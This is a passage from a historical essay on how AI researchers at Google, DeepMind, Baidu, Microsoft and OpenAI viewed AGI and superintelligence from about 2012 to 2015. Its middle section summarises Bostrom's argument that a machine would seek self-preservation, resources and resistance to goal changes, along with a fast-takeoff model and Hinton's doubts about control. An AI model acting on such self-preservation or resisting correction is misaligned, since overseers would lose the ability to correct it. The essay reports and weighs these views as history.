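Le and colleagues then trained the network further on ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled images. It chose the right label out of about 22,000 for 15.8% of images. The best earlier result was 9.3%, and guessing would score less than 0.005%. In a post on Google's blog, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.*, Dean and Ng (2012) credited this improvement to the vast amounts of unlabelled data on the web. But Le and colleagues reported that the same network scored 13.6% without any training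 on unlabelled images. So about two-thirds of the gain came from training a very large network on labelled images, and only about a third from the unlabelled ones.

Even people who had done the work described it inconsistently within about a year. The paper gives the training time as three days, while Ng's slides give it as a week. Markoff reported that accuracy on the 20,000 categories had roughly doubled, but the paper's figures show a rise of 70%. Ng's slides show a doubling, from 9.5% to 19.2%, but in the paper 19.2% is the score on an easier version of the test with about 10,000 categories. Ng may have had newer results, or he may have compared the wrong two numbers.

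The paper's boldest suggestion is that if a network can learn to group faces together without labels, a baby could in principle do so just from seeing many of them. The paper also describes its network as tiny compared with the human visual cortex, which it puts at a million times larger. Dean and Ng wrote in their blog post that an adult brain has around 100 trillion connections, so "we still have lots of room to grow". That would make the whole brain only 100,000 times larger than the network, a tenth of the paper's figure for the visual cortex alone, so these comparisons were clearly very rough.

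David Bader, a supercomputing specialist at Georgia Tech, told Markoff that models might reach the scale of the full visual cortex before the end of the decade. To grow a million times larger by then, networks would have had to double about every four and a half months. But Dean and Ng stated a modest aim for their larger networks, which was to make everyday tools "work better, faster and smarter".

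### The ImageNet result of 2012

Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, had worked on neural networks since the late 1960s, though for most of that time other computer scientists regarded them as a dead end. According to MIT Technology Review's *Deep Learning*, he found a more efficient way to train a network one layer at a time in 2006. He spent a few months at Google Brain in 2012, and Lewis-Kraus reports that Google had to hire him as an intern because he wanted to stay for only three.

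Later that year, Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won the annual ImageNet contest. Their network sorted images into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each image. All five were wrong for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. They had trained the network on about 1.2 million labelled images. It had 60 million adjustable connections, about a seventeenth as many as the cat network, and ran on two gaming graphics cards.

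This result, which relied entirely on labelled images, did more than the cat experiment to convert researchers to deep learning. Learning without labels, the method Dean and Ng had emphasised in their blog post, developed more slowly. In November 2016 Dean told Vanian (2016), in *Google Artificial Intelligence Whiz Describes Our Sci-Fi Future*, that it was still not solved to the same extent as learning with labels.

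In their paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that they expected better results just by waiting for faster graphics cards and larger collections of images. They also thought their network was still many orders of magnitude too small to match the relevant part of the human visual system. Both remarks concern vision. In 2025 the Computer History Museum in California released the original source code, which lets anyone check how the network worked but isn't evidence of what the three researchers thought it might lead to.

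Google hired all three in March 2013 by buying DNNresearch, the small company they had started. Hinton told Lewis-Kraus he had thought Google was interested in their intellectual property, but it turned out to be interested in the researchers themselves.

### What Google's researchers expected

When Markoff asked about the cat experiment in June 2012, Ng said it would be "fantastic" if researchers only had to run current algorithms on a larger scale. But he added, "my gut feeling is that we still don't quite have the right algorithm yet."

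Ng thought that scale mattered a great deal. One of his slides compares ways of learning to recognise ten kinds of object in small images. A crude method that sorts image patches into clusters scored 79.6% with 4,000 clusters, while a sparse autoencoder, from the family of methods used in the cat experiment, scored 73.4%. Ng concluded that the choice of algorithm is important, but that an algorithm able to handle a very large number of features has a big advantage. This view is more qualified than believing that larger networks would be enough.

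A Google employee writing that same week was more excited about the experiment. In Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, the employee listed it among five internal projects that could change the world, and thought it would matter more in the long term than self-driving cars. The employee argued that for the previous twenty years nobody would have had a good use for a computer a million times faster, because progress had depended on other things. Now, the employee wrote, computation was "the key limiting factor for machine learning", and the field had a "meaningful chance" of reaching learning abilities comparable to those of biological systems.

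The post is valuable because its writer was at Google and says the experiment changed their mind. They had been cautiously optimistic since hearing Hinton speak in 2007, and now their confidence had "gone up several notches". But "biological systems" include animals as well as people, and the post refers elsewhere to "animal-level perceptual abilities". The writer also expected to need many new ideas, and noted that a network with near-record scores at reading handwritten digits could fail completely if someone swapped black and white.

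Hinton's stated aim was to find an efficient way of learning complex structure from large amounts of data, and "to show that this is how the brain learns to see". KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* (2014) quotes this but does not date it. Someone who wants to explain the brain presumably thinks that a machine could in principle do what the brain does. But Hinton's aim doesn't show how soon he expected this to happen, and by Legg's account, Hinton did not share Legg's forecast for the 2020s.

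Corrado's own expectations for neural networks are less clear. He told Lewis-Kraus in 2016 that his graduate school had taught them only briefly, as a historical curiosity, which helps explain why so few people worked on them in 2011.

Ray Kurzweil, whose book had persuaded Legg that AGI was coming, joined Google as a director of engineering in December 2012. He had publicly predicted human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity by 2045, so Google's leaders knew his views when they hired him. The hire fits well with the views of Page, who had been talking about AI for more than a decade, but it is weak evidence about views at Google Brain. According to Timelines Wiki, when *Wired* asked Kurzweil in April 2013 whether he was building an artificial brain as part of Dean's programme, he answered only that Dean was "one of my collaborators".

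Together, these records support two of the four claims about AGI and superintelligence. Ng and the anonymous employee thought AGI, or something approaching it, was possible and that large neural networks might lead to it. They gave no dates and did not discuss what would happen after machines reached the human level. Ng soon had a chance to explain his opinion of superintelligence in more detail as the new chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu.

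### How DeepMind's Atari system worked

DeepMind's scientists combined deep learning with reinforcement learning. In December 2013, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described a system that learned to play games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. They called the system a deep Q-network, or DQN. It received the picture on the screen, the score and the list of possible joystick actions, and nobody told it the rules. It learned in these steps:

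1. A program shrinks the last four screens to 84 by 84 grey pixels and passes them to the network. A single screen would not show which way a ball is moving.
2. The network produces one number for each possible action. The number estimates how much reward the player can expect from then on after taking that action, with later rewards counting for less.
3. The system usually takes the action with the highest number. Sometimes it picks one at random, in case it discovers something better. It starts by acting entirely at random, and over the first million frames the share of random actions falls to 10%.
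4. It stores what happened: the screens before the action, the action, the reward and the screens afterwards. It keeps the most recent million of these memories.
5. It draws 32 memories at random and adjusts the network so that each estimate moves closer to a target.

The target comes from a simple rule:

target = reward + γ × (highest estimate for the next screen)

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes future rewards count for less. Suppose the network estimates that moving left is worth 5. The system moves left and gains 1 point, and the network estimates that the best action on the next screen is worth 6. If γ is 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so the estimate for moving left should rise from 5 towards 6.4. At first the estimates are little better than guesses, but training gradually corrects them using the points the system gains, and the corrections spread back to the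 earlier actions that led to those points.

Successive screens look almost the same, and the system's own choices determine which screens come next. If it starts to favour moving left, nearly all its new experience comes from the left side of the screen, and it can get stuck there. Learning from random memories, which researchers call experience replay, reduces this danger by mixing old experience with new. When DeepMind's scientists switched replay off in a later version, performance got much worse, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*.

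Many experts had doubted that combining neural networks with reinforcement learning could work. About twenty years earlier, a network called TD-Gammon had learned to play superhuman backgammon this way, but similar attempts at chess, Go and checkers were less successful. Researchers came to believe that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because rolling dice forces a player to explore. Others then proved that methods like DeepMind's could make a network's estimates grow without limit. Mnih and colleagues couldn't prove that their method would avoid this problem, but it never occurred in their experiments.

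They also ran their network on Krizhevsky's graphics-card code from the ImageNet work, which is why the screens had to be square. By 2013 DeepMind, which had set out to build AGI, was using much the same tools as Google Brain, which had not stated that goal.

### The scores and Legg's milestone

Mnih and colleagues tried the system on seven games. The percentages in the last column of this table come from a formula DeepMind's scientists introduced in 2015 that sets random play at 0% and the human player at 100%.

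| Game | Random play | Human expert | DQN | DQN relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 31 | 168 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −3 | 20 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 368 | 470 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 7,456 | 4,092 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 3,690 | 581 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 18,900 | 1,952 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 28,010 | 1,705 | 6% |

The system beat the human on three games. The paper describes its result on Beam Rider as "close to human performance", although it scored about half as much as the human. According to the paper, the last three games in the table were harder because they require a strategy that extends over a long time. The human had practised each game for only about two hours, whereas the system's 10 million frames of training amount to at least 46 hours of play. However, the human already knew about everyday objects such as balls, and the system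 did not.

In February 2015 DeepMind published results for 49 games in *Nature*. An improved version of the system scored at least 75% on the same scale in 29 of them and beat the best earlier learning methods in 43.

DeepMind's system met only part of the milestone that Legg had named in 2011. It learned many games, but they were all from one console, and it learned them from images without sound. Legg had also required that the system apply what it learned in one game to others, which it could not do. The scientists used the same method for every game but trained a new network for each one, starting from random connections. A network that had mastered Pong was therefore no help with Breakout, although both games involve hitting a ball with a bat.

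Some Atari games remained too hard for AI systems for years. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, named Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye among the hardest. Rewards in these games are so rare that a system exploring at random hardly ever finds one. If the first reward took 20 correct actions in a row, with 18 to choose from each time, a random attempt would have about a 1 in 10^25 chance of success. The odds are better in real games, where several routes may work. Hosu and Rebedea got better results by starting the system from positions that human players had already reached. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), researchers succeeded on 57 games in 2020 with a system that included an extra controller to manage the learning.

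### Suleyman's memory of Breakout

In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, Mustafa Suleyman, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Legg, recalls a day in 2012 when he and some colleagues gathered in the company's first London office to watch recordings of DQN learning to play the Atari game Breakout. After a poor start, it learned to tunnel up the side of the brick wall so that the ball bounced behind the wall and destroyed many bricks at once. He remembers this as the moment when AI became real to him.

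The papers support most of the story. The 2013 paper doesn't mention tunnels, but the system's average score was more than five times the human's, which suggests that it had found a trick like that. The *Nature* paper describes the tunnel.

Suleyman's date of 2012 is less certain. Mnih, the first author of the 2013 paper, completed his doctorate at Toronto that year, and the paper cites a December 2012 article for Krizhevsky's code, so the team probably built the published system in 2013. Suleyman may still be right, because an earlier version could have learned Breakout in 2012, but his date is not reliable enough to show that DeepMind had the system before the ImageNet result.

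No one can check what he felt at the time. Mnih and colleagues concluded only that their method could master difficult Atari games from raw pixels. Scientists often write more cautiously than they speak, and people who had joined a company to build AGI may well have been thrilled. But people also tend to embellish stories in which one afternoon makes everything seem real.

### Google buys DeepMind

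Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. It confirmed the purchase but not the price. The news site Re/code reported $400 million, The Information reported more than $500 million, and later accounts often give $650 million. These are high prices for a company with almost nothing to sell, but they don't show that Google expected AGI, because DeepMind's staff would have been worth a great deal to Google even if AGI was impossible. Facebook had also been interested in DeepMind, and Lewis-Kraus describes six large companies competing so fiercely for deep learning specialists that some starting salaries exceeded a million dollars.

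Page explained some of his own reasons two months later, at the TED conference in Vancouver, but he did not talk about superintelligence. He showed a recording of the Atari system, praised it, and asked the audience to imagine the same kind of intelligence applied to their schedules. He was evidently impressed that one program could learn many games, and he connected it to the helpful software he had been describing since 2000.

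As part of the deal, Google promised to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology. This is good evidence of what DeepMind's founders believed, because they asked for the board while negotiating a sale, when any extra demand could have lowered the price or driven the buyer away. The request also matches the worries that Legg had expressed in writing since 2008. Hal Hodson, who wrote the profile of Hassabis that JPT excerpts, reported in 2019 that a signed agreement would give the board control of any AGI technology that DeepMind created. His source was anonymous, but if the report is accurate, the founders cared enough about AGI to include it in a contract.

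Google's agreement to the board is much weaker evidence of what its executives believed about AGI. An executive who thought AGI was likely within twenty years might have wanted such a board, but one who thought it was a fantasy could have agreed just as readily, because a board overseeing a technology that would never exist would not restrict the company. How Google treated the board afterwards might have helped to distinguish these possibilities, but in the years after the purchase the company declined to say who was on it.

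## 2014 to 2015: researchers at the companies disagree in public

In the two years after Google bought DeepMind, researchers at Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Baidu took public positions on superintelligence, often in response to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Most of their statements are short, but they have dates, so readers can compare them with what the same people said later.

### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

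Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. His *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and became a bestseller. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, reviewed it for the journal *Futures*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human-level AI has a sizeable chance of arriving by the middle of the century, though it could come considerably sooner or much later.
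2. Digital minds have large advantages over brains. People can copy them, edit them and give them more memory and processing power, so AI could go far beyond the human level.
3. The rise to superintelligence might be fast, and one project might get far enough ahead to achieve its goals on a global scale.
4. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A machine as intelligent as Einstein could want only to count blades of grass. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
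5. Whatever its final goal, a machine would have reason to preserve itself, acquire resources and prevent changes to its goals. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
6. A superintelligence would therefore probably be catastrophic for humanity unless people had designed its goals with great care.

Khatchadourian (2015) reported in *The Doomsday Invention*, a profile in *The New Yorker*, that Bostrom also worried that learning to control a superintelligence would take longer than building one. If building it takes 40 years and learning to control it takes 50, work on control is already late. So Bostrom could call for immediate research without predicting that AGI was near.

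For the third step, Bostrom treats the growth of a machine's intelligence as a fraction:

rate of growth = effort to improve it ÷ difficulty of improving it

Suppose, using invented units, that a machine's developers supply 10 units of effort a year, the machine adds effort equal to its own intelligence, which starts at 1, and the difficulty of improving it stays at 10. Its intelligence grows by 1.1 a year at first, almost entirely because of the developers' work. Once its intelligence passes 10, the machine contributes more than they do. Its intelligence grows by 11 a year when it reaches 100, and by 101 a year when it reaches 1,000. But if the difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, growth slows from 1.1 a year to about 0.1 and stays there. As with Chalmers's proportionality thesis, whether an explosion happens depends on how hard the later improvements are.

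The main objections that Brundage collected concern this step. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer, suspected that growing complexity would severely limit AI's progress, which might also explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite their bigger brains. He thought computers might one day be as smart as people and have quick access to far more knowledge, but he considered this very different from superintelligence. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so no single project could improve it much faster than the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found little evidence that spending more on a technology strongly affects how fast it improves.

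These objections don't count against the possibility of AGI. Bengio's and Hanson's are good reasons to doubt a sudden takeover by one machine. Grace's is weaker, because past spending on human researchers may be a poor guide to what happens when machines do the research.

Reviewers of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* disagreed about what he wanted people to do. Goertzel (2015) took him to favour heavy regulation of advanced AI, perhaps allowing only a small group of government-approved researchers to develop it. Brundage complained that the book offered few concrete suggestions.

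### A quarrel about dates

Many AI researchers dismissed Bostrom's worry without addressing these steps. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that it was ridiculous to discuss such things so early because AI was "eons away". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle and had sat on the 2009 AAAI panel, called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex".

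But Etzioni accepted more of Bostrom's view than that phrase suggests. He said that nobody responsible would expect anything remotely like AI within five to ten years, but that most computer scientists would see no reason why it shouldn't happen within a million. Bostrom could have agreed with both statements, since his own claim was that human-level AI might arrive within the lifetime of people already alive. Etzioni thought many of the disagreements were about time scales.

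Stuart Russell, the textbook author and one of Bostrom's strongest supporters in the field, argued that nobody could count on superintelligence being a long way off. He used an example from nuclear physics to show that an expert can be wrong about a breakthrough that is hours away. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day, after reading the remark. But Russell chose this example because the breakthrough came, and his choice leaves out the many predicted breakthroughs in AI that never happened.

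A more recent forecast had gone wrong in much the same way. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) said that describing the content of an image would need another cycle of basic research, which he expected to take at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a system that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio told Khatchadourian that the system only associated objects with words and did not understand the images. He may have been right about that, but his forecast was about describing images.

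### The Puerto Rico meeting and its letter

From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation concerned with threats to human survival, held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. It brought AI researchers from universities and companies together with people who worked on AI's risks. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the institute, told Khatchadourian that somebody had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights.

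All three founders of DeepMind attended the Puerto Rico conference, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The organisers kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's statements without permission (Future of Life Institute, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). These rules probably made people more candid, but they also left some slides and an open letter as the best public evidence of the meeting.

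The letter appeared on 11 January with more than 70 signatures from AI scientists and safety researchers. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge research centre, lists Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the three DeepMind founders, and Peter Norvig and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google among the signatories. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* adds Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory. According to the Future of Life Institute, more than 8,000 people eventually signed. Anyone could sign, so the early signatures are better evidence of opinion in the field.

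The letter calls research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial" "important and timely". Someone who rejected all four claims about AGI and superintelligence could agree with that, since driverless cars also need to be robust. But CIO reported that the letter addressed concerns about AI developing beyond human control.

Researchers could also sign the 2015 letter without having changed their minds since 2009. Horvitz and Selman had written in the AAAI panel's report that, despite the general scepticism, members saw value in more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Horvitz, Selman and Tom Dietterich, who all served on the panel, are among the first four names on the version published in *AI Magazine* as *Letter to the Editor* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015). They asked for something close to what the panel had already supported.

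Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, pledged $10 million for research on AI safety, and Khatchadourian reports that academics applied for the money rather than mocking him. This shows that the subject had become respectable enough for academics to seek grants to study it. But it is weak evidence that the applicants expected superintelligence, because researchers usually need grants.

### Selman's slides on why opinion changed

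The best firsthand description of the change is in slides by Bart Selman, the panel's other chair. The slides are undated, but they refer to a time five years after the panel and are on the Future of Life Institute's website, so he probably showed them in Puerto Rico.

Selman reported a change of sentiment among "a good fraction of AI researchers", who felt that progress was accelerating dramatically. He gave three main causes:

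- **Machine perception had started to work.** For fifty years, researchers had developed methods of planning and reasoning on the assumption that something else would tell the machine what was around it. Selman's example was Stanley, a driverless car from 2005 that in his view drove "blind". Once systems could see and hear, many of these older methods became useful.
- **Deep learning had succeeded.** The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s and had needed computers and data several orders of magnitude larger. Selman took this as support for the "hardware hypothesis" of the roboticist Hans Moravec, which ties progress in AI to computing power.
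- **Companies were investing heavily.** He named Google, Facebook and Baidu, and described the scale as new to the field.

Selman added that nobody had predicted the success of deep learning and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. This was true of most of the field, but Shane Legg had guessed in 2009 that deep belief networks might provide part of what AGI needed.

All three causes concern the pace of progress, and none is an argument for an intelligence explosion. So the people Selman described had probably changed their minds mostly about how soon human-level AI might come, and perhaps about whether neural networks would lead to it. He wrote that more of them now saw human-level AI "and beyond" as approaching, but he didn't explain why they expected AI to go beyond human level. He also gave no numbers, and he may have been wrong about what persuaded his colleagues,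 since people can be wrong even about what persuaded them.

Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, another member of the 2009 panel, gave Khatchadourian a similar reason for changing his view. He said AI was very far away if intelligence consisted of a million separate tricks that evolution happened to find, but might be much closer if intelligence needed only about twenty-three general mechanisms. Computer vision, he said, had turned out not to need a million tricks. He no longer felt the "gaping holes" he remembered from twenty-five years earlier, though he didn't know how to fit the pieces together.

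Selman saw "no consensus" about what to do. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 had faced immediate risks, which physical containment largely controlled. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, he thought, but could hardly restrict the underlying technology, such as face recognition, which already existed. He preferred to build safeguards into the systems themselves, including separate programs to monitor a running AI.

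Selman's slides are less reliable about 2009, because they make the panel sound more open to radical outcomes than its sceptical report does. In 2015 he put the panel's view to Khatchadourian more bluntly, and much closer to the report: "This is interesting, but it's all academic—it's not going to happen." He may have softened that view in the slides out of tact, because he was probably addressing some of the people whose warnings the panel had dismissed. If so, the change between 2009 and 2015 was larger than it appears from the slides.

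David McAllester, who had dissented from the report, was more consistent. He had earlier written in an email about a possible "chain reaction" within decades, and he told Khatchadourian that he was uncomfortable claiming to be 99% certain of safety for fifty years.

### What people at the companies said

The table shows which of the four claims each person accepted or denied in the statements described below it.

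| Speaker | AGI is possible | It may come within decades | It would lead on to superintelligence | The speaker's own work leads there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, DeepMind | Accepted | Accepted, in about a generation | Not mentioned | Accepted |
| Horvitz, Microsoft | Not stated | Not stated | Worth investigating, even if unlikely | Not stated |
| Gates, Microsoft | Accepted by implication | Not stated | Accepted by implication | Not applicable |
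| Ng, Baidu | Not denied | Doubted by implication | Not stated | Accepted in 2013 |

DeepMind's founders gave the most detailed statement, in response to the website Edge's annual question, which in 2015 asked a large group of scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) wrote that some people had become too optimistic and now expected human-level AI "just around the corner". "It's not," they wrote. They thought researchers could overcome the remaining problems, but that it would take "a generation of talented researchers" with plenty of computing power, drawing on machine learning and neuroscience. They said this would leave time to work on safety and ethics.

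This doesn't fit well with Legg's own forecasts. If a generation is about 25 years, the essay implies a date of roughly 2040, whereas Legg's forecast at the end of 2011 had a mean of 2028 and gave about a 90% chance of AGI by 2036. He may have become more cautious, but he went back to 2028 in later interviews. The essay was probably a compromise between its three authors, or their attempt to calm readers at a time when, as they noted, doomsday images were appearing in the media.

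The essay also doesn't cover machines more intelligent than people, the subject of Legg's thesis. In a talk at the Royal Society in London that year, Hassabis described his company's plan as "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, use it to solve everything else." He hoped to build artificial scientists that could help with climate change and disease. But he said that DeepMind's system still failed hopelessly at long-range planning and at waiting for a reward, which a five-year-old can manage.

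Horvitz, at Microsoft, told Khatchadourian why he had set up the 2009 panel. He had been friendly with I. J. Good, who called many of his own ideas "partly baked", and was struck that people outside the field now studied Good's essay on the intelligence explosion like a Bible. Horvitz thought it would be useful to find out whether researchers could prevent a poor outcome, even if the scenarios were "crazy or low-probability".

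Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, was much more worried that AI could threaten humanity. He recommended Bostrom's book, and in a talk in China he said of people who saw no problem, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" But Gates was not an AI researcher, so his concern is not evidence of what Microsoft's scientists believed. Jaron Lanier, who worked in research at Microsoft, told Khatchadourian that the debate was "really about religion".

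Andrew Ng, by then Baidu's chief scientist, made the most famous dismissal. He said he didn't worry about the danger "for the same reason I don't worry about overpopulation on Mars". Khatchadourian attributed the line only to "another leading researcher".

Ng's comparison implies that dangerous AI is possible but too far off to be worth working on, since people could in principle settle Mars and eventually overcrowd it. That is compatible with his slides from 2013, in which he called deep learning "our best shot at progress towards real AI", because even the best approach may be very unlikely to succeed. So the Mars remark doesn't show that Ng had lost interest in AGI.

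Ng's comparison is also a poor answer to Bostrom's argument about timing, because it works only if the danger would develop slowly enough for people to deal with it when it came. Settlers on Mars would notice the crowding over many years and could respond as it happened. Bostrom feared that people might have no such warning with AI, because the step from a machine with the intelligence of a "village idiot" to one smarter than any genius could be small.

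Norvig and LeCun both signed the open letter, but signing it did not commit them to any of the four claims. DeepMind's founders quoted Norvig as saying that people used to ask "Isn't it terrible that AI is a failure?" and now made the same complaint about its success. He was joking about public opinion and did not say how far he thought the success would go.

### Hinton's memory of his own forecast

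Geoffrey Hinton, whose students' network had won the ImageNet contest, was working for Google in 2015 when he gave the main speech at the same Royal Society conference. Khatchadourian found him talking with Bostrom afterwards and wrote down what they said.

Hinton said he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless". When Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good, Hinton answered, "I think political systems will use it to terrorize people." Asked why he was then doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, had once called such temptations "technically sweet".

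Khatchadourian then asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to a child controlling its parents. He said that a baby can control its mother because of biology, but that less intelligent things did not have "a good track record" of controlling more intelligent ones.

So in 2015 Hinton accepted that AGI was possible and spoke of machines more intelligent than people as a possibility, but he rejected an early date. This fits Legg's recollection that Hinton thought Legg's forecast for the 2020s was "pretty crazy". Other eminent researchers disagreed with Hinton about the date. Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning, told Khatchadourian there was a 25% chance of AI by 2030 and a 10% chance that it would never come.

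Sebastian Mallaby tells the same story near the start of his 2026 biography of Hassabis. The Chip Letter's *The Infinity Man* quotes a passage from it in which the dialogue is almost word for word the same as in *The New Yorker*, but begins with the "hopeless" line and leaves out 2070. Readers of that passage could easily think Hinton expected the danger soon.

The passage also leaves out a likely explanation for the word "hopeless". Earlier that day, Bostrom had complained on stage that people fall into two camps, one that thinks controlling AI is probably hopeless and one that thinks it will be easy. When Hinton used the word, he was probably telling Bostrom that he belonged to the first camp.

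Mallaby asked Hinton about the "sweet" remark, and Hinton told him, "It was very apt. That's why I wish I hadn't used it." Hinton regretted the remark but didn't dispute it, which is some confirmation that Khatchadourian quoted him correctly. The matching dialogue in Mallaby's account adds no confirmation, because Mallaby presumably took it from the magazine.

Other retellings change the exchange slightly more. The Wire's review of the biography quotes Hinton as saying that the prospect "is simply too sweet". According to *Book review*, Mallaby also quotes him as saying that there "aren't any examples" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones, though in 2015 Hinton himself had given the example of a baby and its mother. He may have made the stronger statement on another occasion, so it may not be a misquotation, but it is less careful than what he said at the Royal Society.

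When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told *The New York Times* that he, like most people, had not expected AI to become smarter than people any time soon. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* quotes him as saying he had thought it was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". Many other outlets printed the same quote, all from that one interview.

Hinton had told Bostrom that the earliest date was 2070, which in 2015 was 55 years away. Counting from 2015, "30 to 50 years" would mean 2045 to 2065, so he later remembered a somewhat nearer date. People who change their minds often remember their old view as closer to their new one. But "even longer" allows for 2070, and he may have been recalling what he thought in about 2020, when 30 to 50 years would have meant 2050 to 2070. He was right on the main point, that he had thought AI more intelligent than people was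 a long way off.

Hinton used to paraphrase Oppenheimer when people asked how he could work on something so dangerous, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence*, a forum post that reproduces the *Times* interview. He did so in his exchange with Bostrom, eight years before that interview.

Since at least 2015, Hinton had doubted that people could control AI, and he already believed then that agencies such as the US National Security Agency were trying to abuse similar technology. News reports in 2023 still often presented him as suddenly afraid of his own invention. His view of when superintelligence would arrive had certainly changed. According to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, he had thought until 2022 that language models were powerful but worse than people at handling language, and he now suspected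 that what went on in them might be better than what goes on in a brain.

In September 2026 a BBC interviewer asked Hinton about another researcher's estimate that AI had a more than 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. Hinton called the estimate "not unreasonable", according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. That decade ends more than thirty years before the earliest date he had given Bostrom for any kind of AI.

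## 2015 to 2019: OpenAI's emails, AlphaGo and the turn to compute

Most of AI researchers' known statements about superintelligence in 2014 and 2015 were public. OpenAI's founders also wrote to one another about it, and a lawsuit later made many of their emails public. The emails cover the years when OpenAI's leaders concluded that AGI would require enormous amounts of compute, before anyone knew whether they were right.

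### How the emails became public

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left in 2018. In 2024 he sued, accusing its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its purpose as a nonprofit. OpenAI (2024) replied on 5 March in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, a post quoting several old emails, and published many more on 13 December in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024). Other emails came out through the court case, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* arranges both sets by date.

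Musk's lawyers and OpenAI both quoted selectively from these records. Musk's lawyers quoted him as insisting in 2017 that OpenAI remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed longer notes of the same call, in which Musk asked how to turn the nonprofit into something "essentially philanthropic" that was also a company. The main text of OpenAI's March 2024 post quotes an email in which Ilya Sutskever, its leading scientist, expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI, but omits his opening sentence about a hard takeoff, which explains why he thought so.

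OpenAI's choice of which emails to publish also limits what they show about compute. Its defence was that in 2017 it found AGI would cost far more than donors would give, so it needed investors. Compute hardly matters in the 2016 emails and becomes urgent in those from 2017, which supports this defence, but OpenAI had no reason to publish emails that didn't support it. Most of the emails were also to or from Musk, and concern money, recruitment and control. They are good evidence about four people, of whom only Sutskever was a leading AI researcher, and weak evidence about the rest of OpenAI's staff.

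### What the founders planned in 2015

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, it seemed better to him for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" and thought that many of the top 50 or so people would join. Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation".

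A month later Altman sent Musk a plan to build "the first general AI" and use it to give individuals more power. The project would start with a group of seven to ten people. A board of five, including Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology when the right use wasn't obvious. Musk replied "Agree on all" the same day.

Altman evidently thought AGI was possible and that a small new group might build it first, but he gave no date. Neither email mentions machines far more capable than people. He was trying to interest a billionaire, so he had a motive to make the project sound momentous. But he had already made an equally dramatic claim on his public blog in February 2015, when he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

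The founders were more careful when they addressed researchers. The drafts of OpenAI's launch announcement that Musk and Altman exchanged in December 2015 give the organization's goal as "advancing digital intelligence" and do not mention building the first general AI. Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent, and Brockman wanted a message that would appeal to the research community, or at least to the people they hoped to hire. The published version discussed human-level AI only to say that its effects could be very large and its arrival was hard to predict. Someone who read only the announcement would have underestimated how directly the founders were aiming at AGI.

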